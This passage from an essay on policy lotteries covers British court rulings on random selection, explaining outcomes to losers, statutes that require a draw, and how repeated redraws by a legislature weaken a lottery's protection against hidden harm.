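A few British cases suggest how courts might react. According to *Fortunes in the Organisation*, a government department had about 500 qualified applicants for some 30 jobs and rejected about 440 of them by lottery before assessing the rest. A judge upheld this in 1994 on the ground that a random selection can't discriminate if the employer carries it out correctly, and said that the tribunal didn't need to decide whether it was fair. A tribunal in Northern Ireland also accepted a random choice of eight interviewees from 14 qualified applicants. But courts struck down a scheme in Slough that took licenses away from taxi drivers by lot in 1972, and another in Wolverhampton that involved redundancies. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the courts seem to have been more tolerant when a lottery handed out opportunities than when it took away something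 people already had, and many public policies do both.

Reasons also matter to the people who lose. Abramowicz (2021) notes in *Random Selection for Scaling Standards* that someone denied a government payment may still feel fairly treated if the government explains why. A city that draws lots can publish the evidence for using a lottery, the reasons each proposal was or wasn't eligible, and the odds. But the losing side will ask why one eligible proposal won and another lost, and the city can't give a reason for that.

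The safest legal basis would be a statute that requires the draw. Manski notes that courts reviewing an agency's action are supposed to accept the underlying statute unless it is unconstitutional. Under such a statute, the agency would be following the law by adopting whatever proposal it drew.

But a legislature that can require a draw can also undo the result. Suppose a majority of its members like only three of the ten eligible proposals, and they repeal whatever comes up and order a new draw until they get one of those three. Each of the three then has a one-in-three chance of becoming the final policy, instead of one in ten. If one of them does 100 units of hidden harm, the expected harm is about 33 units instead of 10. The draw therefore gives its full protection only if the majority will accept any proposal in the pool.
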